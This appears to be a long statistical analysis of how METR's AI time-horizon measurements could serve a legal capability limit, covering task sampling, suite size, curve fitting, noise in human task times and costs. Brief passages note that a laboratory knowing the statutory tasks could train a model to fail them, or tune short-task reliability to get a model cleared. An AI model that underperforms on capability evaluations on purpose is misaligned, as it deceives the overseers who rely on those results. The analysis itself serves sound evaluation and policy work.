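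An examiner enforcing a limit compares one system's pass rate with a fixed 50%. If the tasks happen to be unusually hard, the system's pass rate falls but the 50% doesn't, so the effect of task difficulty doesn't cancel out as it can when two models are tested on the same tasks. Wang's advice is good for a laboratory checking whether its new model beats its old one, but an examiner gains much less from it.

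### If the law names the tasks

So far the tasks have been a sample, and the examiner has wanted to know how the system would do on three-hour software tasks in general. A law could instead name 70 particular tasks and put a system over the limit if its long-run pass rate on them is at least 50%. No one draws a sample then, so the luck of the draw no longer matters. Only the noise between runs remains, with a variance per task of

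0.25 · (1 − ρ)/m

This goes to zero as the number of runs grows, so repeat runs can answer the question. Wang's example is a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the examiner cares only whether the learner knows the answers to those questions.

*New Report* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, makes the same distinction. It calls a model's performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and its performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling all runs made intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set.

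A fixed test makes fine distinctions much cheaper. When a system's time horizon is 1.1 times the limit, a sampled test needs about 3,700 tasks. A fixed test with the same error rates needs about 1,230 runs in total, or 18 of each of its 70 tasks. At 1.01 times the limit, the fixed test needs about 1,600 runs of each task. The number of runs still grows without bound as the time horizon approaches the limit, but the examiner can repeat the same tasks instead of adding new ones.

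However, the ruling covers only those 70 tasks, which may be easier or harder for the system than other tasks of the same length. Even if the examiner ran them endlessly, the measured horizon would typically differ from the system's horizon on three-hour tasks in general by a factor of about 1.25. A laboratory that knows the tasks could also train its model to fail them.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary across repeat runs of the same tasks. They tested three models in 12 set-ups, running each set-up ten times on the same 500 software repairs. The best and worst of a set-up's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They recommend several runs per task, which makes sense for their question of whether a small improvement on this benchmark is real.

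They also found that setting the temperature to zero did not make the results repeatable and cut one model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. An examiner who lowered the temperature to get steadier results could therefore underestimate what a system can do.

The best evidence for time horizons comes from METR's change of testing software from Vivaria, which it had built, to Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute. METR measured five models on the same tasks with both to check the effect of the change.

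| Model | Horizon with Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon with Inspect (minutes) | Larger divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 1.05 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | 1.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 1.07 |

Most of these gaps are small compared with METR's confidence intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5 with Vivaria, the interval runs from 104 to 1,285 minutes. METR notes that these intervals overstate the variation between runs because they also include uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

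The gaps probably overstate it too, because the software changed between the two measurements. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, and METR suspects that its scaffold helped them perform slightly better. The other three models' scores did not differ significantly, and their horizons differed by 5%, 7% and 34%.

This fits the correlation estimated for GPT-5. With ρ at 0.67 and six runs per task, noise between runs should make up about 8% of the variance in a horizon estimate. If the estimate has a standard error of 0.36, like GPT-5's, two measurements on the same tasks would typically differ by about 15%. The 34% gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is large by comparison, though chance could produce it. When METR compared the two platforms on its newer task suite, the results were closer, at 56 and 57 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 116 and 119 minutes for o3.

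Even with a fixed test, a limit of two and a half hours would have cleared Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 122 minutes and restricted it at 164. More runs would close that gap if chance caused it, but would only measure it more exactly if one platform suits the model better, as seems to be the case for o3. A law that names the tasks would therefore also have to name the software or say who chooses it.

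## Claude Opus 4.5 before and after the task suite grew: what more tasks add

Since repeat runs add little, an examiner who wants more precision mostly has to find more tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. On the old suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes, with a 95% interval from 110 to 1,268. On the new one, the estimate was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

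The estimate barely moved, but the top of the interval fell from 21 hours to 12. Suppose the legal limit is 16 hours and an examiner clears a system only if its whole interval lies below the limit. The examiner would have restricted Opus 4.5 based on the old suite and cleared it based on the new one.

### What the new tasks changed

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more went from 14 to 31.

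Long tasks matter for a strong model because the upper bound of its interval depends on tasks it fails. METR builds the interval by resampling its tasks at random, and some samples contain hardly any long tasks that the model fails. The fitted curve then stays above 50% until far beyond the longest task. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate with the old suite and 2.3 times with the new one.

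On the logarithmic scale, the first interval is ln(1268/110) = 2.44 wide and the second is ln(729/170) = 1.46, so the standard error fell from about 0.62 to 0.37. Resolving a factor of two requires a standard error of at most 0.42 in the loose sense and 0.28 in the strict sense. The old suite met neither requirement, and the new one meets only the loose one.

If the examiner accepts a 5% chance of clearing a system exactly at the limit, the power is

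power = Φ(ln r / SE − 1.645)

where r is the ratio to the limit, SE is the standard error and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. For a system at half the limit, ln r is 0.69. The old suite gives Φ(−0.53), or about 30%, and the new one gives Φ(0.22), or about 59%. The enlargement therefore doubled the chance of clearing such a system, though the examiner would still wrongly restrict it two times in five.

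Other models gained much less, as the standard errors implied by METR's intervals show.

| Model | Horizon on the new suite | Standard error, old suite | Standard error, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 minutes | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 0.31 | 0.31 |
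| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The information about Opus 4.5 (one over the squared standard error) rose by a factor of 2.8, while the information about GPT-5 hardly changed. If the 58 extra tasks had been spread over all lengths like the old ones, every standard error should have fallen by about 14%, which would raise the information about each model by about a third. The intervals are rough, so the small changes in the table may not mean much, but the change for Opus 4.5, the model whose estimate most needed long tasks, is too large to dismiss.

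Adding tasks can also slightly change what a suite measures. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. An examiner who enlarged a statutory test this way could change the effective limit without a vote.

### How large a suite of the same mix would have to be

If METR kept adding tasks and task families in their present proportions, the standard error would be inversely proportional to the square root of the suite's size. For 80% power, the standard error has to fall from 0.37 to at most ln r / 2.487, so the suite has to grow by a factor of at least (0.37 × 2.487 / ln r)².

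| Ratio to the limit | Standard error needed | Growth needed | Total tasks | Tasks of eight hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 1.8 times | about 400 | about 55 |
| 1.5 | 0.16 | 5 times | about 1,200 | about 160 |
| 1.25 | 0.09 | 17 times | about 3,900 | about 530 |
| 1.1 | 0.04 | 94 times | about 21,000 | about 2,900 |

These figures are original calculations for a system measured as precisely as Opus 4.5. They assume bell-curve errors, which is risky with so few informative tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that bell-curve confidence intervals are unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions and can also fail when questions come in related groups. The true requirements could therefore be somewhat higher.

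If every task were as long as the limit, a test at a ratio of 2 would need only 70 to 143 tasks, depending on the slope, compared with about 400 here.

### Why 228 tasks are worth 40 to 80

A standard error can be converted into the number of independent tasks, each as long as the horizon and attempted once, that would give the same precision:

n = 4 / (β² · SE²)

For Opus 4.5 on the new suite, n is about 39 if the slope β is 0.86 and about 80 if it is 0.6. On the old suite, n is about 14 to 29.

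METR's thousand or so attempts on the new suite's 228 tasks therefore gave only as much information as 40 to 80 coin flips. Most of the lost information is due to tasks much shorter or longer than the model's horizon. The table shows how much information one attempt adds, compared with an attempt at a task exactly as long as Opus 4.5's horizon.

| Task length | Horizon divided by task length | Chance of passing (β = 0.86) | Information (β = 0.86) | Information (β = 0.6) |
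|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours 20 minutes | 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 hours 40 minutes | 2 | 64% | 92% | 96% |
| 80 minutes | 4 | 77% | 71% | 85% |
| 40 minutes | 8 | 86% | 49% | 69% |
| 20 minutes | 16 | 92% | 31% | 54% |
| 5 minutes | 64 | 97% | 11% | 28% |
| 1 minute | 320 | 99% | 3% | 12% |
| 5 seconds | 3,840 | 99.9% | 0.3% | 3% |

Information falls off above the horizon just as it does below it, so a task of 10 hours 40 minutes is as informative as one of 2 hours 40 minutes. Even METR's longest tasks, at up to 30 hours, each provide at least 60% of the maximum information. For Opus 4.5, the suite's 82 tasks of under four minutes together provide only about as much information as two to six tasks at the horizon.

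Even the information that 20- and 40-minute tasks add depends on the logistic curve having the right shape, because only the curve connects success at 20 minutes to success at five hours. In the discussion of shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025), one commenter estimated each model's horizon using only tasks of similar length. The overall trend held, but the intervals got somewhat wider.

Correlation within task families removes more of the benefit of adding tasks. With a correlation of 0.5, a family of 16 tasks provides as much information as 1.9 independent tasks, and adding more tasks to that family could never raise this above two. METR's fit gives such a family the weight of four stand-alone tasks, which would be right for a correlation of 0.2.

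Tasks can also be related without belonging to the same family. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks in the original suite, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks between two and four hours. These were mostly cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had been cautious about training the model in that field. METR's resampling treats different families as independent. If a model is weak at cybersecurity in general, it fails tasks in several families together, and the confidence interval is too narrow.

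The examiner also has to estimate the slope from the same data. If the informative tasks lie evenly on both sides of the horizon, this costs nothing, because tilting the curve around its midpoint doesn't move the midpoint. If most of them are shorter than the horizon, the fit has to extend the curve towards longer tasks, and an error in the slope becomes an error in the horizon. The variance of ln h then rises by a factor of

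1 + d²/s²

where d is the average logarithmic distance of the tasks from the horizon and s is their spread around that average, both weighted by information. If the tasks centre on a quarter of the horizon and typically vary around that length by a factor of four, d and s are equal and the variance doubles.

The suite has 82 very short tasks, 31 of eight hours or more, and 115 in between. We can roughly estimate the loss from each source by assuming that task lengths within each group are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, and that the six runs of each task have the within-task correlation estimated for GPT-5.

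| Equivalent number of single attempts at the horizon | β = 0.86 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the suite | 228 | 228 |
| After discounting for distance from the horizon | about 90 | about 114 |
| With six runs of each task | about 124 | about 157 |
| After estimating the slope | about 106 | about 119 |
| Implied by METR's interval | about 39 | about 80 |

The remaining gap, a factor of 1.5 to 2.7, is about what correlation between tasks in the same family would cause. The 79 families average 2.9 tasks each. If they were all the same size and tasks within a family had a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of tasks would fall by a factor of 1.9. Unequal family sizes make the loss larger.

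The slope is a smaller problem than the other two, and the examiner could mostly avoid it by using a slope estimated from earlier models. When METR predicted results on task families it had left out of the fit, a single slope for all models gave better predictions than a separate slope for each. Nguyen and Fithian found the same on 11 of their 12 measures. Using an earlier slope would bias the ruling if the new system's slope were unusual, but that risk is small when most tasks are near the limit.

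### The complaint that long tasks are too few

In an online discussion in April 2026, critics argued that METR's intervals were too wide to separate models with obviously different abilities. For example, GPT-4's interval overlaps substantially with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model released 15 months later. The critics blamed a shortage of long tasks. A strong model passes nearly every task under an hour, so few of the 228 tasks help measure its horizon. They thought this was easy to fix, since METR had the money to add more long tasks.

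*How to game the METR plot* had already noted this shortage. The leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, but the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Passing one or two more of them could raise a model's measured horizon significantly.

The larger task suite did not help for long. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.64. Opus 4.6's horizon was therefore about as uncertain on the new suite as Opus 4.5's had been on the old one.

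METR staff agreed in the discussion that the intervals were wide and that there were too few long tasks, but they did not accept that more money would quickly solve the problem. METR had already made one set of longer tasks with the research group Epoch AI. These were less representative than the existing tasks, and models could do some of them before the set was finished. Timing people on long tasks is also slow and expensive.

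They also replied that the intervals mostly reflect uncertainty about the choice of tasks, which affects all models alike, so differences between models are generally significant even where the intervals overlap. This answers the critics' example well, but it doesn't help an examiner comparing a model with a fixed limit.

### Comparing two models, and comparing one with a limit

Bad luck with the tasks tends to push two models' measured horizons in the same direction, so part of it cancels in the ratio between them. If each horizon has a standard error of SE and their errors have a correlation of k, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

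SE · √(2(1 − k))

With SE at 0.37, the standard error of the difference between two models is 0.52 if their errors are uncorrelated (k = 0), 0.37 if k is 0.5, and 0.17 if k is 0.9. A comparison between two models is therefore more precise than a single horizon estimate only when k is above 0.5.

METR's test of its two software platforms shows how large the effect can be. o3's horizon was 94 minutes on one platform and 78 minutes on the other. The intervals around these estimates overlap almost completely, but METR could tell the two sets of scores apart by comparing them task by task. If the horizons differ as reliably as the scores do, the standard error of their ratio is at most about 0.1, which implies a k of about 0.96.

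That is close to the best case, since both results come from the same model. Different models have different strengths, and Kwa claims only, in a note for METR, that error bars for comparisons are "a bit smaller". METR's two suites give some idea of how stable the ratios are, although they share most of their tasks.

| Comparison | Ratio of horizons, old suite | Ratio of horizons, new suite |
|---|---|---|
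| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 34 | 89 |

The ratio to GPT-4 changed most, as one would expect, because the informative tasks for GPT-4 take a few minutes and those for Opus 4.5 take hours. Luck on one group of tasks has little to do with luck on the other, so the errors don't cancel. The comparison with GPT-5 also changed a good deal, though the two horizons are fairly close. METR's staff are probably right that large gaps between models are real, but we can't tell from a comparison whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another.

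Errors in the human times cancel in a similar way, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all the variations tried.

Neither kind of error cancels when the horizon is compared with a fixed limit of 16 hours. If the measured horizon is too low by a factor of 1.5, the ratio of the limit to the horizon comes out 1.5 times too high.

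The law could recover some of the precision by naming a reference model instead of a number of hours. The examiner would run the new system and the reference model on the same tasks and restrict the new system if it did better. The reference would have to be about as capable as the systems in dispute, and its developer would have to keep it available. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, partly because some were no longer accessible.

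If the limit has to remain 16 hours, someone must still measure the reference model against it. Suppose the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, so that the standard error of their ratio is 0.17. To keep the total standard error at 0.28, the reference model's own horizon must have a standard error of at most 0.22. That would take a suite about 2.8 times the size of METR's, compared with 1.8 times to test one system directly. The examiner could reuse the result for many later rulings, but any error in it would bias them all in the same direction.

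## Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview near the end of the scale: errors that more samples do not remove

METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, and Cotra reported a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March 2026, a statistician at METR analysed the same runs in several other reasonable ways and got estimates ranging from just over 5 hours to 12 hours.

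More tasks would narrow the interval, but an examiner still would not know which analysis to believe. With a limit of 10 hours, one who went by the estimate alone would restrict Opus 4.6 under some of these analyses and clear it under others.

### Why failing an easy task lengthens the horizon

A single logistic curve has to fit tasks that take from one second to 30 hours, and it predicts almost certain success on the shortest ones. For a system with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.86, it predicts about one failure in 290 attempts at a one-minute task, but real systems fail easy tasks more often than that.

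These failures have a large effect on the fit. One failure on a task with a predicted pass rate of 99.9% counts against a curve as much as ten failures on tasks with a predicted rate of 50%. A shallower curve predicts more failures on easy tasks. With a slope of 0.6, the same system should fail a one-minute task about once in 53 attempts.

The shallower curve still has to fit the system's results on medium-length tasks, so it is lower for short tasks and higher for long ones. A strong model's 50% point is among the long tasks, so it moves to a longer task length.

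METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that every task under 15 minutes counted as a success. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, but the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. These figures imply that the slope of the fitted curve rose from about 0.6 to about 1. Both curves give a pass rate of roughly 60% on six-hour tasks, and the steeper one then drops to 50% sooner. No other model's horizon fell substantially, probably because Opus 4.6's horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve.

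Under a 10-hour limit, this would give a laboratory an incentive to make a restricted model more reliable on tasks of a few minutes, because that could get the model cleared without making it worse at anything.

The fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 tilted the curves in the same way. The program had subtracted a penalty, the square of the slope, from the measure of fit it was maximising, which favoured shallow curves. According to METR, this raised the horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones and had less effect on those in between. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

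### A choice of curves

METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the success rate. One multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, so that a system always has at least a one in 200 chance of failing. Another uses the Weibull curve from survival analysis and treats failure as an event that can happen at any point in a task. Others, such as a rolling average over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length, assume no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of about two.

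The logistic curve with one slope for all models puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% below the published figure. This curve best predicted results on left-out task families, but the ordinary logistic curve, the Weibull curve and one of the formula-free methods predicted them similarly well, so its accuracy is weak evidence for the lower figure.

More tasks of every length would help an examiner choose between curves, but a curve of the wrong shape gives a wrong horizon however many results it is fitted to. The examiner can mostly avoid this problem by using only tasks as long as the limit and checking whether the system passes half of them, which requires no curve. The verdict then depends heavily on the tasks' labelled lengths being accurate.

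### The public tasks

METR keeps most of its tasks secret, but 34 of the 228 are public. Leaving these out generally raised or lowered a model's horizon by 5 to 10%, but it lowered Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the fall came from the suite's five public tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. On four of these, Claude Opus 4.5 had passed between none and half of its runs, while Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. The RE-Bench tasks involve optimisation, such as making a program faster, and Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at that. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

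If METR is right, the gap between 12 hours and seven is mostly due to chance, because there are so few long tasks, and more tasks would shrink it. More public tasks would not have helped if the model had memorised public solutions, because it could have memorised those too. This is partly why a legal test would need secret tasks. Under a limit, a leak could also hurt the laboratory, because a model that had accidentally learned the solutions would look stronger than it is and might lose its clearance.

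### How long is a 16-hour task?

A time horizon can be no more accurate than the human times it is based on. METR compared repeated timings of the same tasks and found that about 80% of single human baselines are within a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks with both an expert's estimate and human times, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. On the logarithmic scale, the standard deviations are 0.78 for a baseline and 1.05 for an estimate. Averaging four baselines halves the standard deviation for a baseline, which leaves a typical error of about a factor of 1.5.

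The longest tasks rarely have four baselines. In the discussion of Moss (2026), *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who works with METR said that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had any human completion times. The lengths of the other 25 or so are estimates.

It would be natural to expect the errors to cancel, with some tasks labelled too long and others too short. At the top of the scale they don't. A task can get a 16-hour label because it takes 16 hours or because someone overestimated a shorter task, and shorter tasks are more common. If the logarithms of the true lengths follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the labels have a logarithmic error of σ, then a task labelled L has a typical true length T given by

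ln T = m + (ln L − m) · τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Suppose the available tasks' lengths centre on two hours and typically vary by a factor of four either way. The examiner selects the tasks labelled as 16 hours long.

| Source of the label | Typical true length of a "16-hour" task |
|---|---|
| One expert estimate | 7.5 hours |
| One human baseline | 9.7 hours |
| Four human baselines | 13.7 hours |

When task lengths are labeled from expert estimates, a system with a true horizon of 7.5 hours passes half of the "16-hour" tasks and appears to be exactly at the limit. Adding a thousand more tasks labeled this way would not change the result. More baselines for each task would bring the labels closer to the truth, but timing people on long tasks is expensive.

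METR tested how much this matters for real models in two ways. It first capped every task's length at eight hours, because several tasks probably do take at least that long. This lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, so a few large overestimates of task length can't fully explain them.

The second attempt used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose as the noise increased, and extended that trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise at all. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% with the standard curve and all tasks, and by 26% with private tasks only. METR's overall range for the standard method is a 25 to 40% reduction.

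These percentages are very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes more than doubled. METR could not rule out any correction between zero and 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the correction to the 50% horizon was small.

The next table combines the three choices for Opus 4.6. METR gives the adjusted horizons and the percentage changes, and the figures marked "about" are calculated from them.

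| Curve and treatment of human times | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 11 min |
| Logistic, one slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 5 h 45 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | about 7 h 25 min |
| Standard logistic, adjusted for noise | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| One slope, adjusted for noise | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull, adjusted for noise | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

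After METR adjusts for noise in the task lengths, the three curves agree to within about an hour on all tasks, so much of their disagreement may come from that noise. The shared slope barely changes with the adjustment, which is another reason to prefer it.

### When all the human times are wrong together

So far we have assumed that the error in each task's length is independent. The lengths could also be wrong in the same direction on every task, for example because the examiner hired unusually fast programmers. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated for a shared error in November 2026 would put Opus 4.6's time horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

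Shared errors could make horizons too long or too short. METR says its times are probably too long for an expert, because the people it hires know less about the task than someone doing similar work in their normal job. That would make horizons too long. But METR averages only the successful attempts, and people who failed might have needed much more time. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failed attempts, horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

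A third possibility is that METR's stronger baseliners worked on the harder tasks. Those tasks would then seem to take less time than an ordinary professional would need, and the error would be larger for longer tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this because METR has not published the necessary data.

### Mythos Preview and the 16-hour warning

METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026. It reported a horizon of at least 16 hours and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and that METR called measurements in this range "unstable and less meaningful" than those with better task coverage.

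Five tasks with six runs each give about as much information as seven single attempts, assuming the within-task correlation estimated for GPT-5. If these tasks were the only evidence, the standard error would be between 0.9 and 1.3, depending on the slope, and the time horizon estimate would typically be wrong by a factor of 2.4 to 3.6.

The other 223 tasks affect the horizon estimate only through the fitted curve, which has to extend well past the data for a model this strong. If a system passes 80% of 16-hour tasks, its horizon is 64 hours with a slope of 1 and about 160 hours with a slope of 0.6. The suite has no task over 30 hours that could show which slope is right, so METR had good reason not to give a precise number.

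An examiner with a 16-hour limit might not need to know a system's exact horizon if it is far above the limit, since 64 hours and 160 hours are both over. But to decide whether a system at 14 or 18 hours is over the limit, the examiner would rely heavily on the same five tasks, whereas a strict test at a ratio of 2 needs between 70 and 143 independent tasks of about that length. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

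### How many tasks are worth having

The error in an estimate has a part that shrinks as the examiner adds tasks and a part that stays:

total error² = bias² + variance/n

Here n is the number of independent tasks, the variance is the squared chance error from a single task, and the bias is the error that would remain with infinitely many tasks. The variance and bias are calculated on the logarithm of the horizon. With one run on each of n tasks whose length equals the limit, the variance is 4/β², where β is the slope. For a slope of 0.86, the variance is 5.4.

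Suppose the human times are wrong in a way that makes every horizon come out too low by a factor of 1.3. The bias is ln 1.3 = 0.26, and its square is 0.069. The two parts of the error are equal when

n = 5.4/0.069 ≈ 79

With 79 tasks, the total error is typically a factor of 1.45. Four times as many tasks would reduce it to 1.34, and no number of tasks would reduce it below 1.30. Almost all the money spent on tasks beyond the first 300 or so is therefore wasted. If the bias is a factor of 2.3, as in ErnestScribbler's calculation, it exceeds the chance error after eight tasks.

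For a system within 30% of the limit, extra tasks can make the test less reliable. The table shows the chance that the strict test clears a system. This test is meant to clear a system exactly at the 16-hour limit only 5% of the time. The slope is again 0.86.

| Tasks | 18-hour system, no bias | 18-hour system, horizons read 1.3 times too low | 14-hour system, no bias | 14-hour system, horizons read 1.3 times too high |
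|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2% | 13% | 12% | 2% |
| 280 | under 1% | 27% | 25% | under 1% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 63% | 57% | practically zero |
| 4,000 | practically zero | 99% | 98% | practically zero |

Without bias, more tasks make the right ruling more likely for both systems. If the measurements underestimate horizons, more tasks make the examiner more likely to clear the 18-hour system, which is over the limit, because the safety margin shrinks as tasks are added. With 70 tasks, the examiner clears a system only if its estimate is below about 10 hours, and this margin for bad luck also protects against moderate bias. With 4,000 tasks, the cutoff is about 15 hours, and the bias lowers the 18-hour system's estimate to just under 14 hours.

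The examiner could allow for bias separately by lowering the cutoff by another factor of 1.3. That would hold the chance of clearing a system at the limit to 5% even if measured horizons were 1.3 times too low. But if the human times were correct, no number of tasks would reliably clear a system with a horizon above 12.3 hours. If measured horizons were too high by the same factor, that ceiling would be about 9.5 hours.

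### Where longer tasks are hardly harder

The calculations also assume that tasks get steadily harder for AI systems the longer they take people. Nguyen and Fithian checked this by allowing the relationship between human time and difficulty to curve. They found it close to a straight line on the logarithmic scale, except between two and 30 minutes, where it is so nearly flat that a task's length does little to predict whether an AI system will pass it.

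A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This finding substantially changes the estimates for six models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals, but barely changes those for the strongest models.

A legal limit of 10 minutes would be very hard to enforce. Systems with horizons of five and 20 minutes would pass nearly the same share of 10-minute tasks, and the number of tasks needed is proportional to the inverse square of the slope. If the slope there were as low as 0.2, the strict test at a ratio of 2 would need about 1,300 tasks instead of 70. A minor update could also move a model from well below the limit to well above it. Lawmakers would have little reason to care which side a system was on, because systems on either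 side would have almost the same abilities.

Nobody is likely to propose a 10-minute limit now, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that tasks longer than 30 hours could bring new flat or steep stretches, and that checks on METR's straight-line model would not detect them. Before a legislature chose a limit of, say, a month, someone would need to show that existing systems do worse on two-month tasks than on two-week ones.

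The same paper's model also gives each AI system a general ability score based on its results on all the tasks. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, better than the paper's own horizons do. METR's numbers may therefore work better as a measure of ability than as a number of hours, at least in the flat region. Another option is for a law to limit the ability score directly, but legislators would find a score harder to explain than a number of hours.

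### Writing the method into the law

METR's published intervals are wide enough to cover most of these problems. Every figure for Opus 4.6 in the table of alternatives is inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours except the lowest, which is about five minutes below it. METR thinks the choice of tasks is still a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. Kwa said in a note for METR (2026) that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

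That defence works for a research organisation with 228 tasks. But an examiner who paid for a strict test would have a standard error of 0.28, and a 95% interval around 12 hours would run only from about seven to 21 hours. Most of the private-task figures for Opus 4.6 would then fall outside that interval, so the choice of analysis matters more when the test is more precise.

A law could end the argument over methods by specifying one. The statute, or a regulation under it, would name the curve, the tasks and their official lengths, and the result would be the system's legal horizon. Laboratories could run the calculation themselves, and no one could challenge a ruling by fitting a different curve. This would work best if legislators had picked 16 hours as a convenient line. If they had picked it because they believed systems become dangerous at that point, an official length that was wrong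 by a factor of two would still put the line in the wrong place.

The procedure would also need a rule for replacing leaked tasks, because new tasks can move the effective limit. When METR switched to its current task suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Running some earlier models on both the old and new tasks would reveal such a shift, if those models were still available and had horizons near the limit.

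Mistakes in the official method would have legal force too. A law that adopted METR's program in January 2026 would have included the penalty on steep slopes. Correcting that mistake in March could have cleared models that the examiner had restricted a week earlier, even though their abilities had not changed.

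## Timing people on long tasks: what a task bank costs at two hours, sixteen hours and one month

If a law gives each task an official length, someone has to find out how long the task takes a person. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human baselines for METR's 2025 paper, which took 2,529 hours altogether. About 250 of these were for single-step tasks lasting seconds, so nearly all the time went into the other 558 attempts. People succeeded in 286 of them, or 51%, and each successful time therefore cost almost nine hours of work. (An appendix counts about 460 attempts instead, which would make the success rate 62%.)

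Few of these times are for tasks near 16 hours. METR's current suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of them, one fewer than in the old suite.

Timing three successful attempts at each of the other 26 tasks would take at least 1,250 hours if half the attempts succeeded, and would cost about $187,000 at $150 an hour. METR told donors in its *Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main programmes could use about $5 million in 2026, so the contractors' pay was probably not the main obstacle.

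### What METR paid

METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an undated job advertisement, offered $100 an hour for attempting tasks. Anyone who completed a task earned a bonus of $50 per hour of the average time people took on it, and the fastest person earned another $100 per hour of that average. If six people spend equally long on a task and three of them succeed, the six earn an average of $142 an hour.

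A round $150 an hour is therefore reasonable. METR assumed the same rate when comparing the cost of human and AI research, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, the baselines in the 2025 paper would have cost about $380,000.

### The price of a task bank

A task bank is a stock of secret, human-timed tasks from which an examiner draws tests. The cost of timing people on its tasks is

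cost = n × k × (L/s) × w

where

- n is the number of tasks;
- k is the number of successful baselines per task;
- L is the length of each task in hours;
- s is the share of attempts that succeed;
- w is the hourly pay.

Dividing by s accounts for the failed attempts, which the examiner also pays for. With three successful baselines per task, a 50% success rate and pay of $150 an hour, timing a task costs $900 per hour of its length.

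The strict test at a ratio of 2 needs 70 tasks as long as the limit. For a two-hour limit, timing people on them takes 840 hours and costs $126,000. For a 16-hour limit, it takes 6,720 hours, nearly three times METR's 2025 total, and costs $1.0 million. For a one-month limit, with about 167 working hours in a month, it takes about 70,000 hours, or 35 years of full-time work for one person, and costs $10.5 million.

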